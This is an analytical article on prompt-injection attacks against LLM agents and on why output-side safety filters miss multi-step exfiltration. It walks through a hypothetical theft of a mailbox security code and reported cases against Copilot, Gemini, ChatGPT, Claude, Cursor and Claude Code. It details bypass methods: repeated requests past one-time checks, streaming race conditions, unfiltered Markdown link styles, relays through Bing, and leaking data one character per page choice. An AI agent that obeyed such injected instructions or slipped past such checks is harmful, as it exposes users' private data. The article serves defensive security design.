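# Why output-side safety filters fail against multi-step injected instructions, and what safety by design requires

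## How injected instructions reach an agent, and where a filter can stand

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker places a command in material the software will read in its ordinary work, such as an email, a web page or a job applicant's CV, and the model carries out the command as though its user had typed it. The attack got its name in 2022, when most language models could do little except reply. Its consequences grew with the arrival of agents, which are language models that run in a loop and can call tools such as mail, search or web fetch. An agent that obeys a planted command can make a payment, delete a record or exfiltrate data, which means moving private information to a place the attacker can read.

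Many products defend against injected instructions with an output-side filter, which checks what the model emits, whether text, a link or a request to use a tool. What the filter can catch depends on where it sits in the agent's working cycle and how much of that cycle it checks.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent software first assembles a prompt, a single text containing the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, a structured request with named arguments that makes software act, for instance by printing the contents of a file. After a tool call, the agent software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the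 model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Each new prompt contains the entire previous prompt, followed by the latest call and its result. A sentence that enters with the second tool result is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth step. It also stays there for the user's next request, because Codex resends the conversation history with every turn and replaces it with a shorter version only when it grows too long. An attacker has to place the text only once, and it need not take effect immediately.

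The word "output" has two meanings in this cycle. The model's output is a message or a tool call. A tool's output is what the software returns after running a call, and that text becomes the model's input at the next step. A filter on tool results is therefore an input-side filter. An output-side filter checks messages and tool calls. The tool calls deserve at least as much attention as the messages because, as Bolin points out, a coding agent's main product is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine.

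### A security code in a mailbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread mail. The assistant has one tool that searches and reads the mailbox and another that fetches web addresses. The model calls the mail tool, which returns five messages. One is from an attacker and contains a line of white text on a white background, which a person cannot see but the model reads as ordinary text. In it, the attacker tells the assistant to find the latest six-digit security code in the mailbox and send it to an outside address. An injected instruction is text like this, which an attacker writes and an agent reads as data but may obey as a command.

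If the model follows the injected instructions, it makes a second mail call to search for the message with the code, and the tool returns that message. The model then makes a fetch call to an address on the attacker's server, with the six-digit code in the URL. The server can reply with a blank page, because its request log now contains the code. Finally, the model writes an accurate, harmless summary of the five messages, and the user reads it.

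Models can follow instructions found in their data even when no attacker is present. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client with Phi-3-medium, which they told to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. When a message about a team-building event asked its recipient to reply to confirm receipt, the model issued the call to send the confirmation.

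### Why the model does not keep commands and data apart

Labels in a prompt mark who wrote each part. OpenAI's guide to the prompt format of its gpt-oss models lists five roles in descending order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Tool results come last, so the model should put anything the developer or user has asked for ahead of an instruction inside an email. But the labels are marker tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

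Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role labels affect a model's internal activations. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read those activations, on identical web text under different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then took a conversation about gardening that included the model's written reasoning and relabelled all of it as user text. The wording of the reasoning passages outweighed the new label, and on average the probes still gave them an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text.

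A probe shows what a researcher can read from a model's activations, but it doesn't prove that the same signal drives behaviour. Two further results from Ye and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. The researchers also rephrased an attack that imitates a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

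Computer security has dealt with this mixture of commands and data before. In SQL injection, a website builds a database query by pasting a visitor's input into the text of a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the query language, can get it executed. Programmers solved this with the parameterised query. The database first parses a command that has a gap in it, which fixes the command's structure, and then inserts the visitor's input into the gap, where it can only be a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, conclude from this and from similar repairs to web pages and memory handling that structural changes worked where attempts to recognise malicious input failed.

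The cure for SQL injection relies on a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, and natural language has no such grammar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that for a model there is only ever a "next token". He concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as completely as they can SQL injection. Some tasks also require data to influence an agent's actions. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file wants the file to determine the payee and the amount. A rule that data must never influence an action would block the attacker, but it would also stop the agent from paying the bill.

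Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure how far a given model keeps the two apart. Let *s* be a task, *d* the data for it and *x* a probe, here meaning a short extra instruction. The experimenter runs the model *g* once with the probe among the data and once with the probe among the instructions, and compares the two distributions of replies with a dissimilarity measure *D*:

sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

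A model that simply joins its two inputs together scores zero, because it responds the same way whichever input contains the probe. For real models, the researchers used a proxy that can be counted. In one test, the model must identify the sentiment of a passage of business news that ends with a request to name a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the reply, the model has followed an instruction in the data. Among the probes a model carries out when they appear in the instructions, the score is the share it ignores when they appear in the data. None of the models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, reached high separation.

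David C suggests that developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. On that view, developers should assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and rely on fixed, non-model safeguards to constrain its actions.

### Four places for a check

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. It treats the user, the software that runs the tools and any defence the operator has installed as trusted, and all content that tools return as untrusted. A check can stand at four places between the attacker's email and the attacker's server.

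An input-side filter can scan the five messages before they join the prompt. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried a classifier that checked every tool result and stopped the agent when it detected an injection. It raised so many false alarms that the agent completed noticeably fewer of its ordinary tasks. Lists of forbidden phrases can miss attacks, David C warns, because an attacker can reword a command without limit. In the example, the filter has to recognise the hidden line when it arrives, because the later message with the security code is genuine and contains nothing to flag.

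A filter on the assistant's message to the user would receive an accurate summary and pass it. The filter becomes useful in a variant of the attack where the model makes no fetch call and instead writes a link or an embedded image into the summary, with the code in its address. If the mail or chat window loads images automatically, the code leaks as soon as the summary appears. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends assuming that once an attacker's text is in the prompt, the attacker controls the message as well as the tool calls.

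A filter can check each tool call before it runs, using the tool's name and arguments. *StepGuard* (2026) describes tests of this arrangement, with a guard model in front of every tool execution. In the example, the user asked for the first mail call, and the second is a search that a summarising assistant might make. Only the fetch call sends any data out. A filter that receives only that call cannot tell whether the six digits in the address are a secret or an order number.

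A firewall or proxy at the network boundary can refuse any connection to a destination that is not on an approved list. It does this without having to classify the email as safe or malicious, and it stops the fetch as long as the attacker cannot receive data through an approved site. It does not stop traffic that takes another path. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails.

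A check in front of a tool call can be a classifier that estimates whether the call looks malicious, or a system-level defence that limits what the agent can do regardless of what the model outputs. For example, a system-level rule might forbid all web fetches when the user has asked for a summary. Some system-level designs also attach a provenance label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may see it, which would give the check on the fetch call grounds for treating those six digits as private.

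### The reference monitor as a yardstick

Security engineers have had a standard for such checks since the 1970s. A reference monitor is a small component that every action must go through and that uses fixed rules to decide whether to allow it. Narisetty and colleagues credit the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, and apply its three requirements to agents: the monitor must be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The first requirement is also called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) made it a design principle that the system must check every access to every object for authority, including repeated accesses.

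In the mailbox example, a check that covers the mail-sending tool but not the fetch tool fails the first requirement, however good it is at inspecting mail. A guard that is itself a language model and reads the attacker's text has trouble meeting the second, because the attacker can address instructions to the guard too. The third is easier to meet with a list of twenty approved destinations, which a reviewer can read in a minute, than with a neural network, because nobody can inspect the network's weights and establish which calls it will let through.

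A monitor can meet all three requirements and still enforce a bad policy. If its rules permit fetches to any address, it will let the code out.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

Tests of these defences often use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Clean utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. Neither means much without the other, since a filter that blocked every tool call would reduce the attack success rate to zero but also remove most of the clean utility.

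Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) in which an agent can read and change emails, bookings or balances. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as booking a hotel or paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, each an attacker's goal. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 cases, with 240 in the workspace, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to decide each case, for instance by seeing whether a payment went out. AgentDojo does not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well.

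One of the workspace goals is to send the user's Facebook security code to the attacker's email address, similar to the example above. In the 2024 tests, attacks with goals as sensitive as this one rarely succeeded. However, a low success rate can also reflect an agent's lack of ability. In the same tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and the researchers suggest that weak models often accept an injection but then fail to carry it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a control for this, in which AgentDojo also runs each injection task on its own, as if a user had asked for it, to check whether the agent can do it.

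Test results depend on the attack as much as on the agent. A static attack is fixed beforehand, while an adaptive attack is revised in response to the defence it faces. Ma and colleagues explain that results against static attacks mislead because a defence can score well by reacting to superficial features of the known attack texts, which an attacker removes by rewriting them. AgentDojo is designed to accept new attacks for this reason, and it includes a mild form of adaptation. For each case, it counts the most successful of four differently worded injections, which raised attack success by about 10% over the strongest single wording.

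Rates per attempt also understate what a persistent attacker can do. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which faced an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten attempts and about 99% with a hundred. The lower actual rate at a hundred attempts suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

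## Filters that do not cover every action

An attacker who can try many times will sometimes get past a filter that makes occasional mistakes. Some filters are even easier to get past because they do not run on every attempt. In January 2026, the data-security company Varonis published an attack on Microsoft Copilot that relied on having Copilot make the same request twice.

### A safeguard on the first web request

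Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers, that starts with a link to Copilot's own website. Many AI services let a web address carry a question in a parameter, a labelled field at the end of the address, so that the page opens with the question already in the input box. Copilot also ran the question as soon as the page loaded, so a victim who clicked the link submitted the attacker's text from their own logged-in session without typing anything.

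In the mailbox example, the attacker's text arrives inside a tool result, but in Reprompt it arrived as the user's own prompt, which models normally give more authority. An input-side filter that scanned only tool results would have missed it.

The researchers tried to make Copilot leak data through a web fetch by asking it to put the user's name into an address on a server they controlled and then open that address. The attempt failed, which Varonis attributes to two safeguards. Copilot usually needs a valid reason to fetch an address, and it may review the request and alter sensitive data in it. The researchers supplied a reason by asking for help with a small puzzle that Copilot could solve only by assembling the address and opening it. To get past the review, they told Copilot to make every call twice and compare the results.

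The test used a made-up secret phrase. On the first request, the safeguard removed the phrase from the address. Copilot then repeated the request and sent the phrase with it.

Varonis observed those two results, but its explanation of them is partly inference. Varonis writes that later requests "appear to bypass this protection" and that this is "likely a performance-driven decision". The report's overview states without hedging that the protections apply only to the initial request. Microsoft has not published an account of the fault. A Microsoft spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company had rolled out protections against the scenario and was adding further measures (*New 'Reprompt' Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*).

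Other faults could produce the same pair of results. A check that fails at random will sometimes catch one request and miss the next, and software might skip the check on an identical request because it treats the request as a retry. Varonis does not report how many trials it ran, which would help distinguish these possibilities. Varonis's own explanation is the simplest, and it is consistent with the researchers having built the rest of the attack on it.

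Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, did not have this flaw.

### Instructions that arrive after the first prompt

Repeating a request got one item out. To get more, the researchers moved most of their instructions from the link to their own server. In the opening prompt, they told Copilot to fetch a page, follow its instructions, and start again if anything blocked it. Each page contained a request for one more piece of information and the address where Copilot should send it. When Copilot fetched that address, it delivered the information and received the next instruction.

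In the demonstration, the server requested the user's local time, then their location, then everything Copilot had learned about them, then a summary of their last conversation. An attacker could also base each question on the previous answer. For example, if an early answer indicated that the victim worked in a particular industry, the server could then request details that only someone in that industry would have.

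The original link contains a request to visit a page and carry on from there. The list of data to steal is on the attacker's server, and the attacker can change it between victims. Even a good filter therefore has very little to detect in the opening prompt. Varonis writes that monitoring software on the user's computer does no better, because the leak takes place in the later exchange between Copilot and the server. Closing the Copilot tab did not end that exchange.

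Each stolen item had to leave through a web fetch, so a check on every fetch could have stopped the whole chain, whatever instructions the server sent.

### The check as a state machine

A state machine is a model of a device that is always in one of a small number of states and has fixed rules for moving between them. The safeguard that Varonis describes needs two states, *fresh* and *done*. Let *c* be the cleaning step, which takes a web address and returns it without any private data. The safeguard starts in *fresh* and follows two rules:

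- In *fresh*, clean the address, send the request and move to *done*.
- In *done*, send the request unchanged and stay in *done*.

If the agent requests the addresses *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃, …, the requests that go out are *c*(*u*₁), *u*₂, *u*₃, …. Suppose the assistant in the mailbox example has this safeguard on its fetch tool, and the attacker's email tells the assistant to send the six-digit code twice.

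| Request | State when the request arrives | What leaves under the one-time check | What leaves if the check runs every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch with the code in the address | *fresh* | The address without the code | The address without the code |
| The same fetch again | *done* | The address with the code | The address without the code |
| Any later fetch | *done* | Whatever the agent puts in the address | The address without private data |

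From the second request on, the quality of *c* makes no difference, and the code would get out even if the cleaning step were perfect. The attacker does not have to disguise the code or find out which patterns the check recognises. In this model, the first request need not contain the code, since any harmless fetch moves the safeguard to *done*. If that state lasted for a whole session, an ordinary web search the user made earlier would use up the check. Varonis did not establish how long the state lasted in Copilot.

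The fix is to apply complete mediation to web fetches by removing the *done* state, so that the system sends out *c*(*u*₁), *c*(*u*₂), *c*(*u*₃) and so on. Varonis gives the same advice, asking vendors to make safeguards persist across repeated actions, follow-up requests and regenerated outputs.

How well this repair works depends on the cleaning step *c*. If *c* is a fixed rule that always gives the same result for the same address, the attacker gains nothing by repeating a request. If *c* is a classifier that sometimes misses the code at random, each repetition gives the attacker another chance. An attacker can also split a secret across several requests that each look harmless, and a check on single requests may miss this however often it runs.

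The safeguard could also use its memory to stop repeated attempts. In Varonis's test, the first request would have sent a secret phrase to an unfamiliar server, and the check removed the phrase. Such a request is good evidence of an attack. A state machine could enter a third state, *locked*, whenever it had to clean an address, and then refuse all fetches until the user stepped in. Without some such memory, the model can follow the attacker's instruction to start again after a block with no added restriction.

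The lock would sometimes stop a user's task by mistake, because a legitimate address can contain something that resembles private data. An operator could reduce these interruptions by locking only fetches to unfamiliar servers.

### A sanitiser that ran after the data had left

A check can run on every answer and still fail if it runs too late. Varonis found an example in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files, and published it as *SearchLeak* on 15 June 2026. The attack again begins with a link to a Microsoft site, with the attacker's prompt in a URL parameter. In the prompt, the attacker tells Copilot to search the user's mailbox and put the title of a message in the web address of an image.

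A web page loads an image through an HTML tag containing the image's address. The browser requests the image as soon as it reads the tag, so an email title placed in the address reaches the attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had anticipated markup in Copilot's answers and wrapped them in code blocks, which make a browser display markup as plain text and load nothing.

The wrapping is a sound way to neutralise an image tag, but Copilot applied it only after it had finished generating. Like most chat products, Copilot shows its answer while it is still writing it. The events came in this order:

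1. Copilot began to stream its answer, with the image tag in it.
2. The browser rendered the tag and sent a request for the image.
3. Copilot finished the answer.
4. The safeguard wrapped the answer in a code block.

The request had already been sent when the safeguard ran. Varonis published screenshots of one answer before and after the safeguard wrapped the tag. In the second screenshot the tag is inert text, so a reviewer who looked only at finished answers would conclude that the safeguard had worked.

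Security engineers call this a race condition, a fault whose outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. Varonis recommends sanitising when the page renders the text and treating the stream as untrusted. The page can convert markup to plain characters in each fragment before displaying it, or hold back anything that looks like the start of a tag until the whole tag has arrived and passed the check. Holding back a tag briefly delays a small part of the answer. Wrapping the finished answer is easier to program because the software has the complete text, but a browser starts rendering before the text is complete.

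The race alone did not get the data out, because Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list that tells the browser where it may load images from. The attacker's server was not on that list, but Microsoft's search engine Bing was. Bing's search by image accepts the address of a picture and retrieves the picture using Bing's own servers. The attacker's image tag therefore pointed to Bing and gave it the attacker's address, with the email title included. The policy allowed the browser's request to Bing and did not apply to the request that Bing then sent to the attacker's server.

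Varonis illustrates the result with a line from the attacker's log whose file path contains the words "Your Security Code" and six digits. This is the theft in the mailbox example, carried out through an image. The Next Web notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes, so an attacker who reads one at once may have time to use it.

Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical, although it scored 6.5 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale, which counts as medium. The score is lower because the victim has to click once. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no evidence of exploitation. Varonis stresses that the attack needed every part of the chain. The link delivered the attacker's instructions, the race kept the markup active, and Bing carried the data past the policy, so fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack.

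### A link that the filter did not recognise

EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, did not require the victim to click anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim emailed an employee and waited for the employee to ask Copilot a question. Copilot answers questions by retrieving relevant mail and documents and adding them to its prompt. To make Copilot more likely to retrieve their email, the researchers made it long, covered many common workplace topics, and repeated the same instructions under each heading. The instructions told Copilot to take the most sensitive information from its prompt and put it in the address of a link.

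Copilot had an output-side filter that removed links to external sites from an answer before the user could click them. The answers were in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat window converts into formatted text. Markdown has an inline link style, which puts the address next to the link's words, and a reference style, which puts a label there and the address elsewhere in the text beside the same label. The filter removed only inline links, although both styles look the same to the reader once converted. It had the same gap for images, so the researchers could replace a link that needed a click with an image that the browser would request automatically.

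The filter checked every answer before the user received it. It missed the link because it checked the Markdown text and recognized fewer link styles than the software that converts Markdown for display. Ravia lists several other variants that also got through. Adding the missing styles to the filter would close the known gaps but not any that nobody had found yet. A filter that runs after the conversion can avoid this problem, because links and images then each have a single form, whatever notation the model used. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft has since begun to strip reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, which stops some of these instructions on the input side.

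EchoLeak also had to get around the content security policy. The researchers first found a SharePoint service that would relay a request to another server, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Microsoft Teams service that relayed requests without that condition. Ravia published the list of image sources that Copilot's page allowed at the time, which included Bing, and SearchLeak used Bing as its relay a year later. Varonis advises companies to treat any permitted domain that fetches URLs on request as a possible way for data to leak.

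According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim's researchers had a working version of the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft deployed a full fix in May and published its advisory on 11 June. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

### A send button that nobody had to press

When a link fills in a prompt but leaves the user to send it, the user can check the text before anything else happens. Varonis showed in August 2026 that an attacker could remove this check from Copilot Personal.

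Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) concerns the same kind of link as Reprompt. It reports that the parameter containing the question only fills the input box, and the user still has to press Enter. A second, undocumented parameter made Copilot submit the prompt as soon as the page loaded. In Varonis' account of Reprompt, the question runs without a second parameter. Varonis does not explain the difference, but Microsoft may have changed the behaviour between the two sets of tests.

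The researchers found the parameter by questioning Copilot. Copilot first answered that a prompt could not run without the user's action. They kept asking why, and one explanation named the parameter and described the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. They built a link containing the parameter, and the prompt ran.

After that, the prompt could make Copilot do anything that a prompt typed by the user could. In the tests, Copilot searched the user's connected Gmail account, retrieved the full text of a message containing a password, and sent data to an outside server by fetching an address that contained it. The researchers encoded the stolen text, partly to avoid filters that look for passwords and similar patterns in outgoing requests. Encoding helps evade a check that does run, but it is unrelated to the missing confirmation. Varonis does not report that Copilot needed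 to repeat any request.

CoSnitch also included a web page with hidden instructions that made Copilot write to its memory, which stores facts about the user across conversations. Varonis found that the planted entry stayed until the user deleted it by hand, even if the user changed their password or ended the session. In one demonstration, the entry made Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless.

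A filter that examined only the conversation in which the user opened the page would have one chance to catch that instruction. Later conversations would start with the instruction already in memory. To cover them, a check would have to run both when Copilot writes to its memory and when it reads from it, or keep web page text out of memory entirely.

Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the patches on 18 August 2026. The company has seen no sign that attackers used the flaw.

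### Checks that end with the turn

Google had a more careful rule for its assistant Gemini, which was still called Bard when the security blog Embrace The Red examined it. The blog's *Google Gemini* reports that when Gemini read a document or image containing an attacker's instructions, it would call tools that look up flights, hotels or videos, but not the Workspace tool, which gives access to the user's mail and files. The rule stopped Gemini from using private data after reading untrusted text, and it did not depend on recognising an attack.

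However, the rule applied only to the turn in which the untrusted text arrived. A turn is one user message and the work that follows it. The blog's author wrote an email telling Gemini to wait for the user's next request, then find a particular document and print it. Gemini summarised the email in the first turn. In the second, the user asked something else, and Gemini called the Workspace tool and printed the document.

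This rule can be modeled as a state machine with a flag that marks the conversation as containing untrusted text and resets when the user sends another message. But the attacker's sentence stays in the prompt, which the agent loop carries over from turn to turn. To be accurate, the flag would have to stay set for as long as the sentence remained in the prompt, and also after any shortening of the conversation, since a summary can preserve an instruction.

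Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* reports the same gap for Gemini's memory tool. A planted instruction made Gemini end its summary of a document with a friendly question, and when the user answered yes, Gemini stored false facts about them. The blog recommends requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted text has entered a chat. This closes the gap, but users would have to confirm many more tool calls in any conversation that includes outside material. Google judged both the likelihood and the impact to be low, it seems partly because the attack needs the user to continue the conversation. Gemini also shows a notice when it saves a memory.

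Google has since tightened the rule. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by SafeBreach, a company that tests security products, reports that instructions to act on the user's next reply failed in every attempt against the newer defence. SafeBreach then got around this defence by making Gemini's record of the conversation differ from what the user noticed. That method fakes the user's approval, a separate problem covered in its own section. SafeBreach reported the method in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved content classifier had stopped it.

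### Approvals and deny rules in coding agents

Coding agents run commands on a developer's own machine, so they usually ask before doing anything new. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can start extra tools listed in a project's configuration file. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting software to language models. Each entry in the file has a name and a command that starts the tool, and Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared.

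Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor attached a user's approval to an entry's name, so if the command changed later, Cursor ran the new one without asking. An attacker who could write to a shared project could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command with one that opened a connection to the attacker. The new command would run each time the colleague opened the project. *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists versions 1.2.4 and below as vulnerable.

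The user had reasonably approved the command on the screen, but Cursor then applied that approval to a different command. Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a new version on 29 July. In the researchers' tests of that version, any change to an entry, even an extra space, triggered a new request for approval.

Approving an entry's exact text is not enough if the entry runs a script, because an attacker who can edit the script can change what happens without touching the entry. The approval would have to cover the script's contents too. Users may also approve frequent requests without reading them, particularly when most changes are trivial.

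Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write deny rules that forbid particular commands. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* describes how these rules could go unenforced. When a line joined several commands, Claude Code split it into parts and checked each one. If there were more than fifty parts, it skipped these checks, including the deny rules, and asked the user for permission to run the whole line.

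Adversa AI, a security company, tested this with a rule against curl, a common program for sending and fetching web data. Claude Code refused to run curl when it was the only command. When the testers put fifty commands that do nothing in front of it, Claude Code displayed a message that the line had too many parts to check individually and asked whether to proceed. If the user agreed, curl ran. Adversa calls the bypass silent, which is too strong for this test because Claude Code did disclose the missing check. However, it did not tell the user that one of their rules forbade a command in the line.

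The reason for the limit is better documented than in the Reprompt case. Adversa had access to leaked source code for Claude Code. According to an internal ticket in that code, long lines made the interface freeze. According to a comment beside the limit, legitimate users do not write lines with more than fifty parts, and asking the user is a safe default. That was a fair assumption about people who type commands by hand, but an agent can generate a long line in a moment, and an attacker can prompt it to do so with a project file that lists dozens of plausible build steps. Adversa adds that in an automated pipeline with nobody present, the software may approve the request by itself.

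Adversa argues more broadly that security checks in agents use the same tokens as the user's work and will always face cost pressure. Its proposed fix weakens that argument in this case, because it would first compare every part of the line with the deny rules, which is a simple text match, and apply the limit only to the later analysis, which takes more computation. A simpler option is to refuse any line that exceeds the limit. According to Adversa, a newer parser in the same code already checked the deny rules before giving up on a long line, but Anthropic had not enabled it in the public version.

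It is less clear when Anthropic fixed the fault. On 4 April 2026 Adversa added a note that version 2.1.90 had "seemingly" fixed it, quoting a phrase from the release notes about deny rules that degrade when parsing fails. In NewReleases' copy of those notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, the phrase is in a list of fixes for PowerShell, the Windows command language, but Adversa's rules were for Bash, the usual command language on Linux and Mac. The phrase may therefore describe a different, related fault.

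Anthropic's change log lists another fix to the Bash rules, which now also match a forbidden command when another program launches it. Before this fix, a rule could miss a command because it ran inside a wrapper, much as Copilot's filter missed a link because of how the link was written.

### The gap between check and effect

Most of these safeguards contained a sensible rule. Copilot removed the secret phrase when it checked the address, the code block disabled the image tag, and the deny rule stopped curl on a short line. The attacks succeeded because the safeguards did not check some actions before they took effect, or checked them only after they could no longer be undone.

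In one version of this problem, which programmers call "time of check to time of use", something changes after a program checks it and before the program uses it. Cursor's approvals are a clear example. In SearchLeak, the use came before the check. Gemini's rule ran at the right moment in the first turn but was no longer in force when the attacker's instruction took effect in the second.

The general remedy is to check each action immediately before it takes effect, in the exact form that will take effect. This means checking the final address of every web fetch, the whole command as the computer will run it, and the page elements that a browser is about to load. If the check cannot finish because the input is too long or the parser fails, the action should not go ahead. Claude Code instead prompted the user for a decision, even though the user had already written a rule denying the action.

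Each of these measures makes the system slower or less convenient, which helps explain why the gaps existed. Anthropic's engineers were dealing with a frozen interface. Streaming exists because users dislike waiting for a complete answer, and one-time approvals exist because users dislike answering the same question repeatedly. A designer can often keep most of the convenience by making the final check fast, for example by comparing an address with a short list, and running any slower analysis only on the cases that pass.

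Testing a filter on a collection of malicious texts will not reliably find these faults, because the filter may catch every text when it runs. A more direct test is to compare a log of the checks with a log of the actions. Every fetch, command and image request should have a matching check that finished earlier and examined the same content. In the Reprompt test, these logs would have shown two fetches and, if Varonis is right about the cause, one check.

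## Filters that judge each step on its own

Suppose an operator fixes all of these faults, so that the filter checks every web fetch just before it runs, including the repeated request that got through in Reprompt, and recognises any secret in an address. The filter still judges each request on its own, so an attacker can extract a secret that no single request contains.

### Six digits in six requests

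In the mailbox example, the agent has found a six-digit security code. This time the attacker's website has ten ordinary pages, numbered 0 to 9, and the attacker's email tells the agent to open the page for each digit of the code in turn. If the code is 482913, the agent opens pages 4, 8, 2, 9, 1 and 3, and the attacker reads the code from the server's log. The attacker wrote all ten addresses before the code existed and can use them on every victim. A filter that looks for the code in each address finds at most one digit, or none if the attacker names the pages after birds instead of numbering them.

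Information theory measures such a leak in bits. Choosing one of *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits. A six-digit code is one of a million possibilities, or about 19.9 bits. A choice among ten pages conveys about 3.3 bits, so six choices are exactly enough to leak the code. More generally, *k* requests to a site with *N* pages can encode *N*ᵏ different messages, so the attacker needs the smallest *k* for which *N*ᵏ is at least a million.

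| Pages the agent can choose from | Bits per request | Requests needed for the code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 |

A filter without memory permits a fixed set of requests, so if it permits each of the ten pages, it also permits every sequence of them. A more accurate classifier would not change this, because none of the ten addresses contains anything private. The filter could refuse the whole site, but it would need some reason to treat the site as untrusted.

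The attacker must still recover the order of the digits. Requests can arrive out of order, and a browser that has stored a page may not request it again, so a repeated digit could be lost. Preparing ten pages for each of the six positions, sixty in all, solves both problems because each address then identifies both a digit and its position.

### Letter-by-letter leaks from ChatGPT and Claude

*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack of this kind on ChatGPT, which users can connect to their mail and files. In earlier attacks, the injected instructions had told ChatGPT to add private data to the end of a web address. Radware reported one such attack, ShadowLeak, in June 2025, and OpenAI notified it of a fix on 3 September. According to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, ShadowLeak led to OpenAI's next safeguard,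 which let ChatGPT open a web address only exactly as it had received it.

In ZombieAgent, the attacker's email contained a complete web address for each letter and digit and one for the space. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, ChatGPT read the email, looked for sensitive information and opened the addresses that spelled it out. It never altered an address, so it didn't break OpenAI's rule against doing so. To preserve the order of the characters, the researchers supplied a separate set of addresses for each position. A block of ten characters takes 360 addresses, not counting spaces. The requests left from OpenAI's servers before the user saw any answer.

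Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025. Three days later, it sent an improved version that it claimed succeeded 100% of the time, though it does not say how many trials it ran. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, according to Radware's timeline, which does not describe the fix.

Willison (2026) described a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude. Claude's fetch tool could open addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site that told Claude to find the user's profile by clicking through an alphabetical directory one letter at a time. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which it could draw from its memory of past conversations. The server generated the links, so each page could continue from the letters already chosen.

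Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages. This removed the easiest way for an attacker to give Claude a set of addresses to choose from. An attacker whose pages appear in search results may still be able to supply addresses, but Claude would need to retrieve enough of them to form an alphabet.

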